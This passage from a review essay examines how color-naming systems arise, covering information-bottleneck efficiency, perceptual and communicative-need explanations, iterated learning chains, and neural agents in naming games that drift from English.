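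They therefore also looked for convex color systems that are complex but inefficient. In one method, they chose a few chips as examples and assigned every other chip to the nearest one, which always produces convex categories. They then changed the examples step by step to make the words less informative. A second method started with one category per chip and merged categories in the least informative way. The two methods produced 971,525 perfectly convex systems with 3 to 17 categories. Many were far from the frontier, and the highly inefficient ones looked very unlike human systems. Convexity therefore doesn't guarantee efficiency, even in the color space that people's categories fit so well. The number found isn't a measure of how common such systems are, because the researchers were searching for them.

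### The reply from the IB side

A supporter of the IB theory can argue that, although strange systems lie near the frontier, the systems exactly on it are mostly human-like. Zaslavsky and colleagues found an average gNID of 0.18 between languages and their optimal systems. This hardly changed when they matched each language with an optimal system of the same complexity (0.21) or replaced CIELAB with CIELUV (0.19). The main exceptions were the simplest languages. If languages are under pressure toward the frontier, the theory predicts well where most of them should end up.

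However, human languages aren't exactly on the frontier, and the random systems tend to lie closer to it. Any band along the frontier wide enough to include typical human languages therefore also includes many systems that resemble none of them. Something other than distance from the frontier must explain why people have the systems they do. One possibility is repeated learning by new speakers, which Carlsson and colleagues went on to study. Human systems also match the optimal ones much less closely when all colors are equally frequent, as they were for Chaabouni and colleagues' agents, so agents that reached the exact optimum in that game could still be quite unlike people.

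The rotation test is better evidence for the IB side. Imel and Zaslavsky repeated it for both efficiency and convexity. Rotated systems remain highly convex, so only 13% of the human systems were more convex than all of their rotated variants, whereas 93% were more efficient than all of them. The researchers then trained a logistic regression to tell each real system from a rotated one. It was almost always right when given only efficiency, and much less accurate when given only convexity. Adding convexity to efficiency improved it by a statistically significant but very small amount. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers calculated efficiency from the full naming probabilities and convexity from only the most common name for each chip, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

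But the test covers only rotated systems. If someone compared a WCS language with one of the dissimilar random systems and always guessed that the more efficient one was the WCS language, they would be wrong more than half the time.

### Efficiency as evidence of resemblance

Closeness to the frontier does rule out many systems that are unlike human ones. Hue-only systems and most rotated human systems tend to fall short of the frontier. Systems that assign words to chips at random convey almost nothing, according to Zaslavsky and colleagues. An emergent code as efficient as a human language is therefore more likely to have human-like categories than a code we know nothing about.

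It is hard to say how much more likely efficiency makes a system to resemble a human one. In the sample of Carlsson and colleagues, 62% of the random systems were within a gNID of 0.29 of at least one WCS language. The share could be different for efficient codes from a naming game, because a formula produced these systems and trained agents may favor different ones. Among systems already near the frontier, greater efficiency seems to be no evidence of resemblance, since the dissimilar random systems were slightly more efficient than the similar ones.

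To find out whether a code is human-like, researchers therefore have to compare its categories directly with human ones. The comparison takes little extra work, because gNID uses the same naming probabilities and need distribution as the efficiency score.

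## How perception and communicative need shape the categories

When an invented code does match human color naming, the experimenters may have supplied part of the match with the inputs. Experiments on color can give agents information about people in four ways:

- The coordinates come from CIELAB, which is fitted to human vision, so colors that look alike to people start out close together.
- The colors are the 330 chips of the World Color Survey (WCS), each at the highest saturation available for its hue and lightness.
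- The speaker may see each color with Gaussian noise as wide as human uncertainty about color.
- The need distribution may reflect which colors people talk about.

The main experiments all use the coordinates and the chips but differ in perceptual noise and in how often each color comes up. Chaabouni and colleagues gave their agents exact colors and made all colors equally frequent. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* also treats the speaker's meaning as a single exact color in its theory, although its agents trained with various levels of noise. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker and colleagues took the coordinates, the noise and the need distribution from the model that Zaslavsky and colleagues built for human languages. Their agents matched human languages well, but these inputs can't be the whole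 explanation, because agents they trained for communicative success alone matched poorly.

### Two ways to break a tie

On the evenly spaced ring of four hues, grouping red with yellow and green with blue is exactly as efficient as grouping yellow with green and blue with red. Either perception or communicative need can make one grouping more efficient than the other.

Suppose that red and yellow look alike, and so do green and blue. Each meaning still gives a probability of 1/2 to its own hue, but now gives 3/8 to the similar neighbor and 1/8 to the other. A listener who hears a word for red and yellow now has only a 1/8 probability left for green and blue. The accuracy of the first split rises from 0.19 to 0.46 bits, and the accuracy of the second falls to 0.05. An uneven color space therefore favors boundaries between hues that look very different.

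Now suppose the hues are evenly spaced again, but people talk about red and yellow 40% of the time each and green and blue 10% each. A speaker with one word for red and yellow uses it 80% of the time, so the first split has a complexity of only 0.72 bits and an accuracy of 0.12. The second split, which gives red and yellow different words, has a complexity of 1 bit and an accuracy of 0.21. It scores better than both the first split and a single word when β is above about 4.7. No other way of dividing the hues between two words does better, although four words would. Unequal need therefore puts a boundary between the two hues people talk about most.

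| Ring | Red and yellow / green and blue: complexity, accuracy | Yellow and green / blue and red: complexity, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Even spacing, equal need | 1, 0.19 | 1, 0.19 |
| Uneven spacing, equal need | 1, 0.46 | 1, 0.05 |
| Even spacing, unequal need | 0.72, 0.12 | 1, 0.21 |
| Uneven spacing, unequal need | 0.72, 0.30 | 1, 0.06 |

In the last row, perception and communicative need favor different boundaries, and the boundary falls where perception favors it. If the hues were more evenly spaced, it would fall where need favors it instead. The location of a boundary is therefore not enough to show which of the two determined it.

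The WCS chips are unevenly spaced in CIELAB, which is why, according to Zaslavsky and colleagues, real languages are more efficient than rotated ones. But part of the unevenness comes from the choice of chips. Some hues can be much more saturated than others, and more saturated chips lie further from gray, where neighboring hues are further apart. If all the chips had the same saturation, the hues at each lightness would form a much more regular ring. *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms* raises a similar concern about a study of the Hadza, a community in Tanzania. That study found traces of English-like categories in Hadza color naming, but its test colors varied strongly in saturation, which could have produced the pattern. Agents that learn from the same kind of chips could pick up the same pattern.

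### Warm colors and cool colors

The best-known argument for need comes from Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*. They used 80 of the WCS colors and calculated the listener's surprise, the measure that Kågebäck and colleagues later used for their agents, separately for each chip c:

S(c) = −Σ p(w|c) log₂ p(c|w)

The sum runs over all the words that speakers use for the chip. In all 110 WCS languages, warm colors such as red and yellow had lower values than blues and greens, so people can communicate them more precisely. The researchers found the same pattern in new data from speakers of English, Bolivian Spanish and Tsimane', a language spoken by about 6,000 people in lowland Bolivia.

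To explain this, Gibson and colleagues analyzed 20,000 photographs in which people had marked the main object. The objects tended to be warm-colored and the backgrounds cool. The researchers argue that because people mostly talk about objects, they need to be more precise about warm colors.

Gibson and colleagues also argue that cultures differ in how much they need color words. The average surprise was 4.88 bits in Tsimane' and 3.80 in English, equivalent to choosing among about 29 and 14 equally likely color chips, respectively. In another test, participants named an object and then a second one that differed only in color, such as a yellow banana followed by a green one. Tsimane' speakers used color words much less often than English speakers, but more often for manufactured objects such as cups and combs than for fruit and vegetables. The researchers conclude that industrial goods make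 color words more useful because they often differ only in color.

The photographs can't show the direction of causation. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that warm colors may already stand out to primates, and that fruit may have evolved those colors to attract animals that spread its seeds.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, tested whether perception alone could make color naming more precise for warm colors than for cool ones. For each of 111 languages, they used k-means to divide the same 80 chips into as many clusters as the language had color terms. This algorithm assigns each chip to the nearest cluster center in CIELAB, moves each center to the average of its chips, and repeats. It uses no information about what people talk about, but the resulting categories were also more precise for warm colors.

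When need was estimated from the photographs, the surprise for each chip in the artificial systems correlated strongly with its surprise in real languages (r = 0.73). When all colors were treated as equally frequent, the correlation was significant only after the researchers left out the lightest and darkest rows (r = 0.57). The artificial systems lack real languages' precision about light colors, so the clusters do not completely reproduce human naming. The warm–cool difference is weak evidence of need, because agents that receive CIELAB coordinates could develop it without having any reason to talk more about warm colors.

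### Estimating need without assuming the answer

Researchers choose or estimate the need distribution in several ways.

| Need distribution | How researchers obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | They give every chip the same frequency | People may talk about some colors far more than others |
| Salience-weighted | They find what share of each color's appearances in photographs are in objects and not backgrounds | A rare color can score highly if it appears mainly in objects |
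| Least-informative | They find the frequencies at which a language's words would convey the most about the chips | It depends on the naming data that it helps to explain |
| Based on best examples | They find the most even frequencies that put each word's center at its best example | The best example may not be the center |

Zaslavsky and colleagues used the least-informative distribution for their main results on human languages. For a given language, it must satisfy

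p(c) ∝ 2^(−S(c))

so the colors that a language names most precisely get the highest estimated need. Suppose a language has one word for red, one for yellow, and one for green and blue together. Its words convey the most if speakers use all three equally often. The method therefore gives red and yellow a need of 1/3 each and leaves the last third for green and blue to share.

The argument can become circular here. The speakers might have separate words for red and yellow only because these colors look very different to them. The method would still produce a high estimate of the need for both, and a theory that used this estimate would then predict the same separate words the estimate came from. Testing the theory on languages left out of the estimate doesn't remove the problem, because perception would have shaped those languages in the same way.

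The k-means clusters show that this can happen. Zaslavsky and colleagues made the clusters using only distances in CIELAB, but applying the method to them still gave a higher estimate of need for warm colors. The estimate from real languages favored warm colors less strongly, and the two chips with the highest need were a light one and a dark one. The researchers attribute the difference to features of real languages that do not simply reflect perception. This is a fair inference, but those features could come from something other than need, such as the way people learn words.

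Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore also turned to the photographs, which contain no naming data. If a need distribution suits a language perfectly, S(c) rises by one bit for each one-bit rise in −log₂ p(c). The salience-weighted distribution came close to this relationship (r = 0.83), while the one derived from the clusters did not (r = 0.32). The researchers conclude that need affects color naming beyond what perception would predict. However, the formula for surprise contains the need distribution, so part of the correlation is automatic, and a distribution that varies more from color to color will tend to produce a higher correlation. The salience-weighted distribution also correlates with a color's distance from gray (r = 0.49), so it may partly measure how much a color stands out.

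The photographs are also less helpful for predicting category boundaries. In the earlier comparison of real languages with optimal ones, estimating need from photographs gave no closer match than assuming equal need for all colors. Only the estimate based on naming data improved the match. Some of this improvement may come from the score itself, because gNID weights each color by its estimated need.

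### Estimating need from best examples

Speakers in the survey had named all the chips and also picked the best example of each color word. Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, reduced the risk of circularity by estimating need from the best examples and testing that estimate on the names.

They assume that a word's best example is the average of the colors that speakers use it for, weighted by how often speakers need to refer to each one. Imagine a word that covers only two shades, 10 CIELAB units apart, with a best example 3 units from the first shade. The average falls there only if speakers using the word mean the first shade 70% of the time. With many colors, more than one distribution of need fits the best examples, so the program chooses the most even one.

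The estimated need, averaged over 130 languages, varied as much as 36-fold across colors. It was highest for colors such as bright yellow and red and lowest for browns and blue-green pastels. Twomey and colleagues then used a close relative of the information bottleneck to predict which chips each word should cover. For 84% of the 110 WCS languages, these predictions were significantly better than predictions that assumed equal need for all colors. The color categories of Karajá, spoken in Brazil, and Waorani, spoken in Ecuador, had fitted the shape of color space poorly, but the theory explained them well once it included need.

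Part of the improvement came from differences between languages. Estimated need was higher than average for white and medium blues in Waorani, and for pinks, medium reds and light greens in Martu-Wangka, an Australian language. The typical distance between one language's need and the average was 9.9 CIELAB units, nearly as large as the 11.2 between the average and equal need for all colors. Needs were 8.4% more similar among communities in the same ecological region, but sharing a language family made no significant difference. These results suggest that a single universal need distribution, like the one in the IB studies, is a rough approximation. *Efficient human-like semantic representations* (2018) also mentions that the least-informative distributions vary between languages and may reflect different needs.

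This is better evidence for need than the least-informative method provides, but the two parts of the survey are not fully independent, because the same communities supplied both, using the same words and chips. If a highly saturated chip attracts people's attention, it could affect both their choice of best example and the shape of the category around it. Twomey and colleagues found only a small correlation between saturation and average need (0.13). They argue that if saturation had dominated the choice of best examples, their estimates would not have improved the predicted names. That argument doesn't rule out a factor that affects both kinds of data. But all the communities saw the same chips, so saturation can't explain why estimated needs differ between languages.

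The method also assumes that speakers use all of a language's basic color words about equally often. Earlier laboratory studies found that the best example of a color category is not at its center, but they calculated the centers as if people needed to refer to every color equally often. Researchers could test both assumptions with records of how often people mention different colors.

### A network trained only to recognize objects

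A network can develop color categories without playing a naming game. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) studied a network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. It received the red, green and blue values of each pixel, not CIELAB coordinates, and never exchanged messages with another network.

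To see how this network grouped colors, the researchers replaced its final layer and left the rest unchanged. They trained the new layer to sort images of a colored word into four to nine classes, each covering a narrow band of hues. Then they tested it on all the other hues to find the borders between classes. They repeated this 900 times, shifting the training bands a little around the hue circle. If the network had no color categories of its own, the borders should have shifted with the bands.

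When the bands moved, most of the borders stayed in roughly the same places, at about seven points on the hue circle. The researchers also trained another network directly on seven color categories and simulated borders that moved with the bands. The results overlapped 74% with the seven-category network and 48% with the simulation, so the categories were fairly stable but not rigid. Ten people did a similar task, matching colors to one of seven colored disks, and their borders largely agreed with the network's. For both the people and the network, the categories were narrow between red and yellow and broadest in the greens.

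De Vries and colleagues also trained the same type of network on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. This network had some stable borders, but it did not divide the hues in a human-like way. This suggests that the colors in the photographs are not enough to produce human-like categories and that the training goal also matters. The comparison is limited because the second task had only two classes and may have required much less detail about color. The researchers also judged the difference by eye, without calculating a similarity score.

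These results complicate the case that communication creates color categories. De Vries and colleagues suggest that models of communication may predict human categories because they account for which colors are useful, not because communication creates the categories. If so, a naming game could attach words to groups that a network had already formed. This could matter for Gualdoni and colleagues' agents, which saw photographs through a pretrained vision network. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents had no such training, but they received colors as coordinates in CIELAB, a color space designed so that distances approximate the differences people perceive.

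The object network also depended on people, who took the photographs with cameras that record color for human eyes and chose the 1,000 kinds of object. The experiment rules out conversation and CIELAB as explanations, but not human vision or human interests.

### Agents with other senses or goals

Agents with different senses might divide colors differently. The calculations on the ring show that the most efficient split changes when hues become more or less alike. But trained agents may not adopt that split, because many other systems are nearly as efficient.

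In simulations by Baronchelli and colleagues, agents with an arbitrary sensitivity to hue did not reliably reproduce the World Color Survey (WCS) pattern. This is some direct evidence that perception shapes the categories, although those agents were not neural networks.

In people, differences in perception may not translate directly into differences in words. Languages spoken where ultraviolet light is strong more often lack separate basic terms for green and blue, possibly because this light discolors the lens of the eye and so changes the colors that reach the retina. Hardy, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *Sunlight exposure cannot explain "grue" languages*, dispute that sunlight is responsible. Their earlier work suggests that the visual system compensates for the change in the lens, and they consider differences in communicative need a simpler explanation. Josserand, Meeussen and colleagues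 (2023), who had proposed the link with sunlight, discuss both points in a reply. An artificial agent might likewise learn to compensate for an unusual camera, which would make its words hard to predict from the camera alone.

The biological origin of the division between warm and cool colors is also unsettled. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* traces the two-way division to contrasts between signals from the eye's cone cells. *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception*, however, places the dividing line between the axes of those early signals and the red–green and blue–yellow axes of color appearance. An agent without human-like sensors has less reason to develop the division if it comes directly from the cones, but might still develop it if it comes from the colors of useful objects and the agent deals with the same objects.

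The evidence from trained networks on how goals shape categories comes from comparing object recognition with scene recognition. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* instead calculates categories by grouping the average colors of objects in photographs so that the groups are as informative as possible about what each object is. These categories only partly matched those of human languages. This suggests that identifying objects by color accounts for some human category boundaries, but the calculation involves neither agents nor conversation.

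A more direct test would keep the naming game and the networks the same and change only the inputs. For example, researchers could stretch one axis of CIELAB or make blue the most frequent color, then check whether the boundaries between words move where the theory predicts. Chaabouni and colleagues did part of this when they repeated their experiment with Gibson and colleagues' salience-weighted need distribution. Their main results held, but these concern efficiency and complexity, not where the boundaries lie.

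## What new learners and new partners change

In most of the experiments so far, the same two networks play together throughout. But children learn color words from a limited number of examples, other children later learn from them, and nearly everyone talks to more than one person. Researchers have added new learners and new partners to the naming game in separate experiments. Chains of new learners develop efficient codes that also resemble human ones. Extra partners make word meanings more compact, but can move them further from the human words that the agents started with.

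### Neural iterated learning

*Iterated learning* means passing a naming system from one learner to the next, each seeing only a sample of the previous learner's usage. Carlsson and colleagues combined it with a naming game, using an algorithm called neural iterated learning that Ren and colleagues had published in 2020. Each generation has a new speaker and a new listener, both with random weights, and goes through three phases:

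1. Learning: The speaker trains on 300 color–name pairs from the previous generation's speaker. The listener then learns by playing the game with the new speaker, whose weights stay fixed.
2. Interaction: The two agents play the same game, and the training algorithm now adjusts both networks. The game is the one that Kågebäck and colleagues used, in which a close guess earns partial credit.
3. Transmission: The program draws 300 colors at random and the speaker names them. These pairs become the lesson for the next speaker.

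The first lesson in a chain pairs colors with random names. The program can draw the same chip more than once. If all chips were equally likely, 300 draws would include about 197 different chips on average, and the new speaker would have to work out names for the rest. A chain ends after 250 generations, or earlier if complexity and accuracy have changed by less than 0.1 bits over the last ten generations.

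Carlsson and colleagues ran 100 chains for each vocabulary size from 3 to 10 words, and another 100 in which the speaker had 100 words available. The final codes were close to the efficiency frontier, with a median inefficiency (ε) of 0.07. All of them, including those from the 100-word chains, fell within the range of complexity found in the World Color Survey (WCS).

The codes also resembled human languages more than the randomly generated efficient systems did. The researchers also started chains from the 302 random systems that were efficient but unlike any WCS language. The average gNID from the nearest WCS language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and median inefficiency fell from 0.09 to 0.07.

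The drop from 0.38 to 0.25 is limited evidence, because the researchers had picked those starting systems for being unlike human languages, and almost any large change would have brought them closer on average. The comparison between the chains that began with random names and the full set of random systems is better evidence, because it involves no such selection. But it also favors the chains. In all three phases, colors came up as often as the need distribution of Zaslavsky and colleagues specifies, which comes from human color naming. The random systems were made without it. Some of the chains' greater resemblance to human languages could therefore come from the need distribution rather than the learning. Running the chains with all colors equally frequent would help to separate the two effects.

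### Removing learning or communication

To find out which part of the algorithm matters, Carlsson and colleagues ran it once without the game and once without the later generations.

When speakers only learned from earlier speakers, the codes became simpler than human languages, and about 6% of them ended up with the same word for all colors. Rare words can disappear by chance. If a speaker uses a word 1% of the time, a lesson of 300 pairs will leave it out with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A new speaker that has never seen a word used has little reason to use it. Even if the word's frequency stayed the same, it would have only about an 8% chance of appearing in each of 50 lessons in a row. When the agents also play the game, losing a useful distinction lowers their reward, which works against this loss.

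The learning-only codes were still efficient for their level of complexity, as even a single word for all colors is.

When a single pair of agents played the game without passing their code on to later generations, the codes were more complex, and many exceeded the human range. Carlsson and colleagues conclude that learning makes codes simpler, communication makes them more informative, and the two together produce codes similar to those of human languages. They add that the explicit complexity penalty used by Tucker and colleagues may not be necessary, since passing a code on to new learners has a similar effect.

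This is a reasonable reading of the results, but the communication-only version lacks more than new learners. It also has only one phase of interaction, 1,000 training steps long, whereas a full chain can have 250 such phases. A better control would let one pair keep playing for as long as a whole chain. The result also depends on the game. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents were never replaced by new learners either, and their codes stayed within the human range. In their game, a finer distinction helps only when the distractor is similar enough to be confused with the target, while in the partial-credit game it can help in any round.

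Carlsson and colleagues compared the three versions by efficiency and complexity, but did not report how closely the codes from the two reduced versions resemble human languages. The comparison therefore shows more clearly why the full chains have a human level of complexity than why their category boundaries are human-like.

### Three-term systems

The simplest vocabularies are a sharper test because their optimum under the information bottleneck (IB), which includes a yellow category, differs from the human systems.

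Carlsson and colleagues clustered the final codes by similarity and picked the most typical code in each cluster. The three-term codes formed two clusters. The typical code in the larger one looked much like the three-term systems in the WCS, and the typical code in the smaller one looked like the IB optimum. The researchers suggest that human three-term systems are good solutions that are easier to reach through repeated learning than the best one.

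Among the four-term codes, 93% were in clusters that matched both the optimal system and a WCS language. The other 7% had separate terms for blue and green but no clear term for dark colors, a combination that does not occur in the WCS. All the clusters of five- and six-term codes matched human systems fairly well.

The three-term result is the best evidence that how a code develops matters, as well as how efficient it is. A theory based only on distance from the frontier predicts the wrong system, while most chains end up near the right one. The need distribution can't easily account for this, since the IB optimum uses the same one. The evidence is modest, because the researchers matched clusters to languages by looking at one typical code from each. They also leave open which features of the algorithm are responsible.

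### Chains of human learners

Xu and colleagues ran laboratory chains in which people learned from one another's labels but never communicated. Their naming systems came to resemble those in the World Color Survey. Participants saw six examples of each invented word, and the examples stayed on the screen while they answered.

The reason for running such chains comes from a proof by Griffiths and Kalish (2007). Suppose that each learner starts with a *prior*, a probability p(h) for each possible naming system h that reflects how natural the learner finds it before seeing any examples. After seeing examples d, the learner adopts a system with probability p(h|d), following the rules of probability. If the systems in use at one generation already follow the prior, the systems at the next generation, h′, have probability

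Σ_d p(h′|d) Σ_h p(d|h) p(h) = Σ_d p(h′|d) p(d) = p(h′)

The distribution of systems therefore stays equal to the prior from one generation to the next. Griffiths and Kalish showed that chains with other starting points also approach the prior, so the systems late in a long enough chain reflect the learners' biases rather than the system the chain began with. People may not learn exactly as the proof assumes, but the proof explains why Xu and colleagues could treat the final systems as a reflection of human biases.

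To check whether those biases were simply a preference for English categories, Xu and colleagues asked nine other English speakers to sort the same colors using *black*, *white*, *red*, *green*, *yellow* and *blue*. These nine systems were much more like one another than like the final systems from the chains. The chain participants were evidently not just relabeling English categories, although English may still have influenced them.

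Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, later scored these chains with the IB model. Over successive learners, the systems moved unevenly toward the frontier and became more like the optimal systems. In all but two chains, the last system was more efficient than all 1,000 permuted versions of itself. This is probably an easy test, since shuffling a system tends to scatter its categories. The overall trend across many learners is more informative.

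The result also only partly matches Carlsson and colleagues' simulations. In both cases, learning without communication led to efficient systems, but most of the human chains settled on systems of intermediate complexity, while the networks' codes tended to become too simple. Imel and colleagues suggest that people may have a flexible preference for informative words even when they have nobody to talk to, or that the result may be an artifact of how the experiments were designed.

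### Do learners prefer simple or informative systems?

Researchers already disagreed about what learning contributes before Imel and colleagues' analysis. In *Language evolution in the lab tends toward informative communication* (2015), Carstensen, Xu and colleagues reported that the color systems in the human chains became more informative over time, as did systems of words for spatial relations in new chains. This suggested that learners prefer informative systems.

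Carr, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Simplicity and informativeness in semantic category systems*, argued that a preference for simplicity can produce the same pattern. They simulated chains of learners who divide an 8 × 8 grid of meanings into at most four categories. Some learners had a prior that favors simple systems:

p(L) ∝ 2^(−complexity(L))

Complexity here is not the IB measure. It is the number of bits needed to describe the categories as sets of rectangles on the grid, so a system is simple if it has few categories and each forms an unbroken block. Other learners had a prior that favors informative systems:

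p(L) ∝ 2^(−cost(L))

The cost is the listener's average surprise on learning which meaning the speaker had in mind. It is low when there are many categories and each one groups similar meanings.

With the simplicity prior, scattered categories soon joined into blocks. The blocks happened to be fairly compact, so the systems at first became more informative too. Informativeness fell again when the chains began to lose categories. With the informativeness prior, the chains kept all four categories but otherwise hardly changed. The learners divided the grid into four compact quarters only when Carr and colleagues made this prior 500 times stronger.

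A rise in informativeness early in a chain therefore doesn't show which of the two preferences learners have. Later in the chain, learners who prefer simplicity should lose words and end up with categories that depend on only one of the grid's two dimensions, while learners with a strong preference for informativeness should keep all four words and divide the grid into quarters.

Carr and colleagues tested these predictions with 224 people and an 8 × 8 set of circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. Each participant studied half the circles four times, then named all 64 from memory. Each of the 12 chains ran until two participants in a row produced identical systems. Two chains ended with one word, one with two, eight with three and only one with all four. Of the ten that kept any distinction, eight divided the circles by angle alone, two by size alone, and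 none into quarters. Over the first ten generations, the systems became simpler and easier to pass on, but not more informative.

This is strong evidence for a preference for simplicity in that task. It also suggests why the color chains seemed to favor informativeness. They stopped after 13 learners, possibly before the loss of words would have shown, and participants could look at the examples while they answered. People may simplify more when they have to remember a system from a training session, which is harder.

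The circle chains also appear in Imel and colleagues' analysis, where they become more efficient. The same data can support both findings because a system that loses a word may give the listener less information and still move closer to the efficiency frontier, where simpler systems need less accuracy. But the efficiency result is less secure for the circles than for the colors. It depends on how much attention people pay to angle compared with size, and Imel and colleagues chose the value that made the chains look most efficient. They used the same value for every chain and generation, so the choice can't by itself explain a trend over time, but it does make the final systems look more efficient.

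Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call the preference. A learner who extends each word to similar colors will produce categories that help a listener, whether or not the learner cares about being understood. The sides still disagree about whether learners would keep distinctions that are hard to learn but useful to others. The loss of words in the circle experiment suggests that they often would not.

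### How a single learner changes a system

Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, looked more closely at what happens within one generation. They used a *self-organizing map*, a type of network that other researchers had found to make some of the same mistakes as children learning color words. The map is a 13 × 13 grid of cells, each of which stores a color and its associations with words. When the map receives a named color, it adjusts the best-matching cell and its neighbors. The affected area shrinks during training, so the map learns broad distinctions before fine ones.

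For each WCS language, 50 simulated learners received 50,000 examples. The learners started with a single word for all colors, then added distinctions and moved along the frontier until they came close to the language they were learning.

The learners might have stayed near the frontier only because the languages they were taught were already efficient. Gyevnar and colleagues therefore also taught them a rotated version of each language, chosen to be as inefficient as possible. The learners again stayed close to the frontier, and they learned the rotated languages less accurately than the real ones. In both cases, the languages they ended up with were on average more efficient than the ones they were taught, but the gain was about twice as large for the rotated languages.

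Gyevnar and colleagues explain this by a match between how the map learns and how the IB model represents meaning. The map extends a word from one color to others nearby in CIELAB, and a speaker's meaning in the IB model spreads over nearby colors in the same space. Such a learner's mistakes are therefore mostly harmless to communication, because it confuses colors that a listener would hardly distinguish. For other kinds of words, learning and meaning may not match. The researchers give the example of numbers, where children may learn the first few words with a mental system that tracks individual objects, while the efficiency model assumes approximate quantities.

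The experiment may also help explain why human languages occupy only the simple end of the frontier. The learners did well on optimal systems of up to about 2.5 bits of complexity, which they learned more accurately than real languages, but their accuracy dropped on more complex systems. Highly complex color vocabularies may therefore be rare because they are hard to learn. However, the map has only 169 cells and each example alters several of them, so it was bound to have some such limit. Finding out whether people's limit is in the same place would require studying people.

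Gyevnar and colleagues' conclusion that learning alone could explain how color naming evolved goes further than their experiment, which followed learners for one generation. A small move toward the frontier in each generation does not determine where on the frontier a chain will end, and Carlsson and colleagues' learning-only chains often ended at systems simpler than any human one. Gyevnar and colleagues also found no learner that passed through a more informative system than the one it was being taught, so learning in their simulations cleaned up a system without adding detail. Some other pressure, most plausibly the need to communicate, must preserve useful distinctions.

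### Agents that start with English

New partners pose a different problem from new learners. Two people who talk regularly often develop private conventions, which psychologists call *conceptual pacts*. Two networks can do the same. A speaker with only one partner can use a word in ways that no other network would understand.

*NeLLCom-Lex* and its follow-up by Zhang and colleagues make such changes easy to see because the agents start with English words. The training data come from a game in which one person described a colored chip and another picked it out from three. Zhang and colleagues used about 12,400 successful rounds with one-word descriptions. The speaker network learned to name the target as people had, and the listener network learned to pick the chip that people's words referred to. The two networks then played the game with new colors, with no reward for keeping to English.

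Play raised the agents' success at the game from 87% to 94%, but it also changed their words. Average convexity fell from 0.60 to 0.24 as words came to cover scattered patches of color. *Semantic drift*, the distance in CIELAB between the center of a word's meaning for the agents and its center for people, rose from 10.3 to 39.7 units. Even a difference of 8 units is easily visible.

The agents also became less like people in how they adapted to context. Both people and the agents trained only on English chose more specific words when the other chips were similar to the target. After play, this effect was about half as strong in the agents.

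Zhang and colleagues then varied the number of listeners, each of which had learned English separately. The speaker played with them one after another. The total amount of play stayed the same, so with 30 listeners the speaker spent only one training epoch with each. The researchers also tried repeating examples of rare color words during the English training until each word had at least 100 or 200 examples.

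| Listeners | Minimum examples per word | Words used | Convexity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (English training only) | – | 13.6 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| 1 | – | 31.8 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| 5 | – | 23.6 | 0.28 | 42.0 |
| 30 | – | 21.7 | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 39.0 | 0.22 | 35.1 |
| 30 | 100 | 29.7 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
| 1 | 200 | 42.6 | 0.20 | 27.1 |
| 30 | 200 | 37.2 | 0.26 | 27.7 |
| People | – | 49.0 | 0.32 | – |

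The human convexity score of 0.32 is not comparable with the higher scores of the WCS languages. Zhang and colleagues scored words as people used them in the game, where the same shade might be "purple" in one round and "magenta" in another, and this overlap lowers the score. They also gave rare words as much weight as common ones. The target here is therefore a score near 0.32, and the agents trained only on English scored above it, probably because they used so few words.

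With 30 listeners and no repeated examples, convexity rose back to 0.31, almost exactly the human value. The researchers attribute this to private conventions failing when the partner changes. One listener may have learned that "green" also covers a patch of pinks, but the next one has not, so the speaker loses rounds by using the word that way. The smaller vocabulary could also have raised the score, since fewer words are used for each region of color space, but it can't be the whole explanation. With 30 listeners and at least 100 examples per word, the speaker used 29.7 words and scored 0.37, while the speaker with one listener and no repetition used 31.8 words and scored 0.24.

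### How a more regular vocabulary can be further from English

More listeners made the categories more convex but increased their drift from 39.7 to 49.2 units. Both can happen together because convexity depends only on a category's shape and drift depends only on where its center lies.

In a hypothetical row of twelve shades, numbered 1 to 12, English speakers call shades 5 to 8 "green", so the center of the English category is 6.5. The table shows three ways agents might use the word.

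| Shades called "green" | Center | Drift | Convexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 12 | 7.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 9, 10 | 6.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the word is irregular but still mostly means green. In the second, it is perfectly regular but no longer covers any shade that English speakers call green. The third row shows a weakness of the drift score. The word has no drift even though it also misses every green shade, because its two patches lie on either side of the green ones.

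It is still surprising that partners who all know English lead the speaker further from it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that talking to a group increases the pressure for a consistent system, whether or not that system is human-like. A shrinking vocabulary may also contribute. Across the settings with play, speakers that used fewer words generally drifted more. When a speaker drops some words, the rest have to cover more colors, which moves their centers. With 30 listeners, the speaker had little time to establish unusual words with any one of them and may have fallen back on a smaller set of general terms. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not vary vocabulary size independently.

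It would also explain why repeating rare words helped. In the original data, the most common word had 2,585 examples and the average word 328, so the agents learned many rare words poorly and could easily start using other words for those colors during play. With at least 200 examples per word, the speaker kept more of its vocabulary, and drift fell to about 27 units with one listener and 28 with thirty. But convexity also fell, to 0.20 and 0.26. Zhang and colleagues consider 30 listeners with at least 100 examples per word the best overall compromise. A minimum of 200 would be better for reading the agents' words as ordinary English, although even then the typical word is far from its English meaning.

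The setup with 30 listeners is not much like a community. The listeners never communicate with each other or become speakers, and the one speaker is never replaced, so its changes can build up from partner to partner. The setup also differs from Carlsson and colleagues' test, in which each new speaker has to learn the whole system from a sample.

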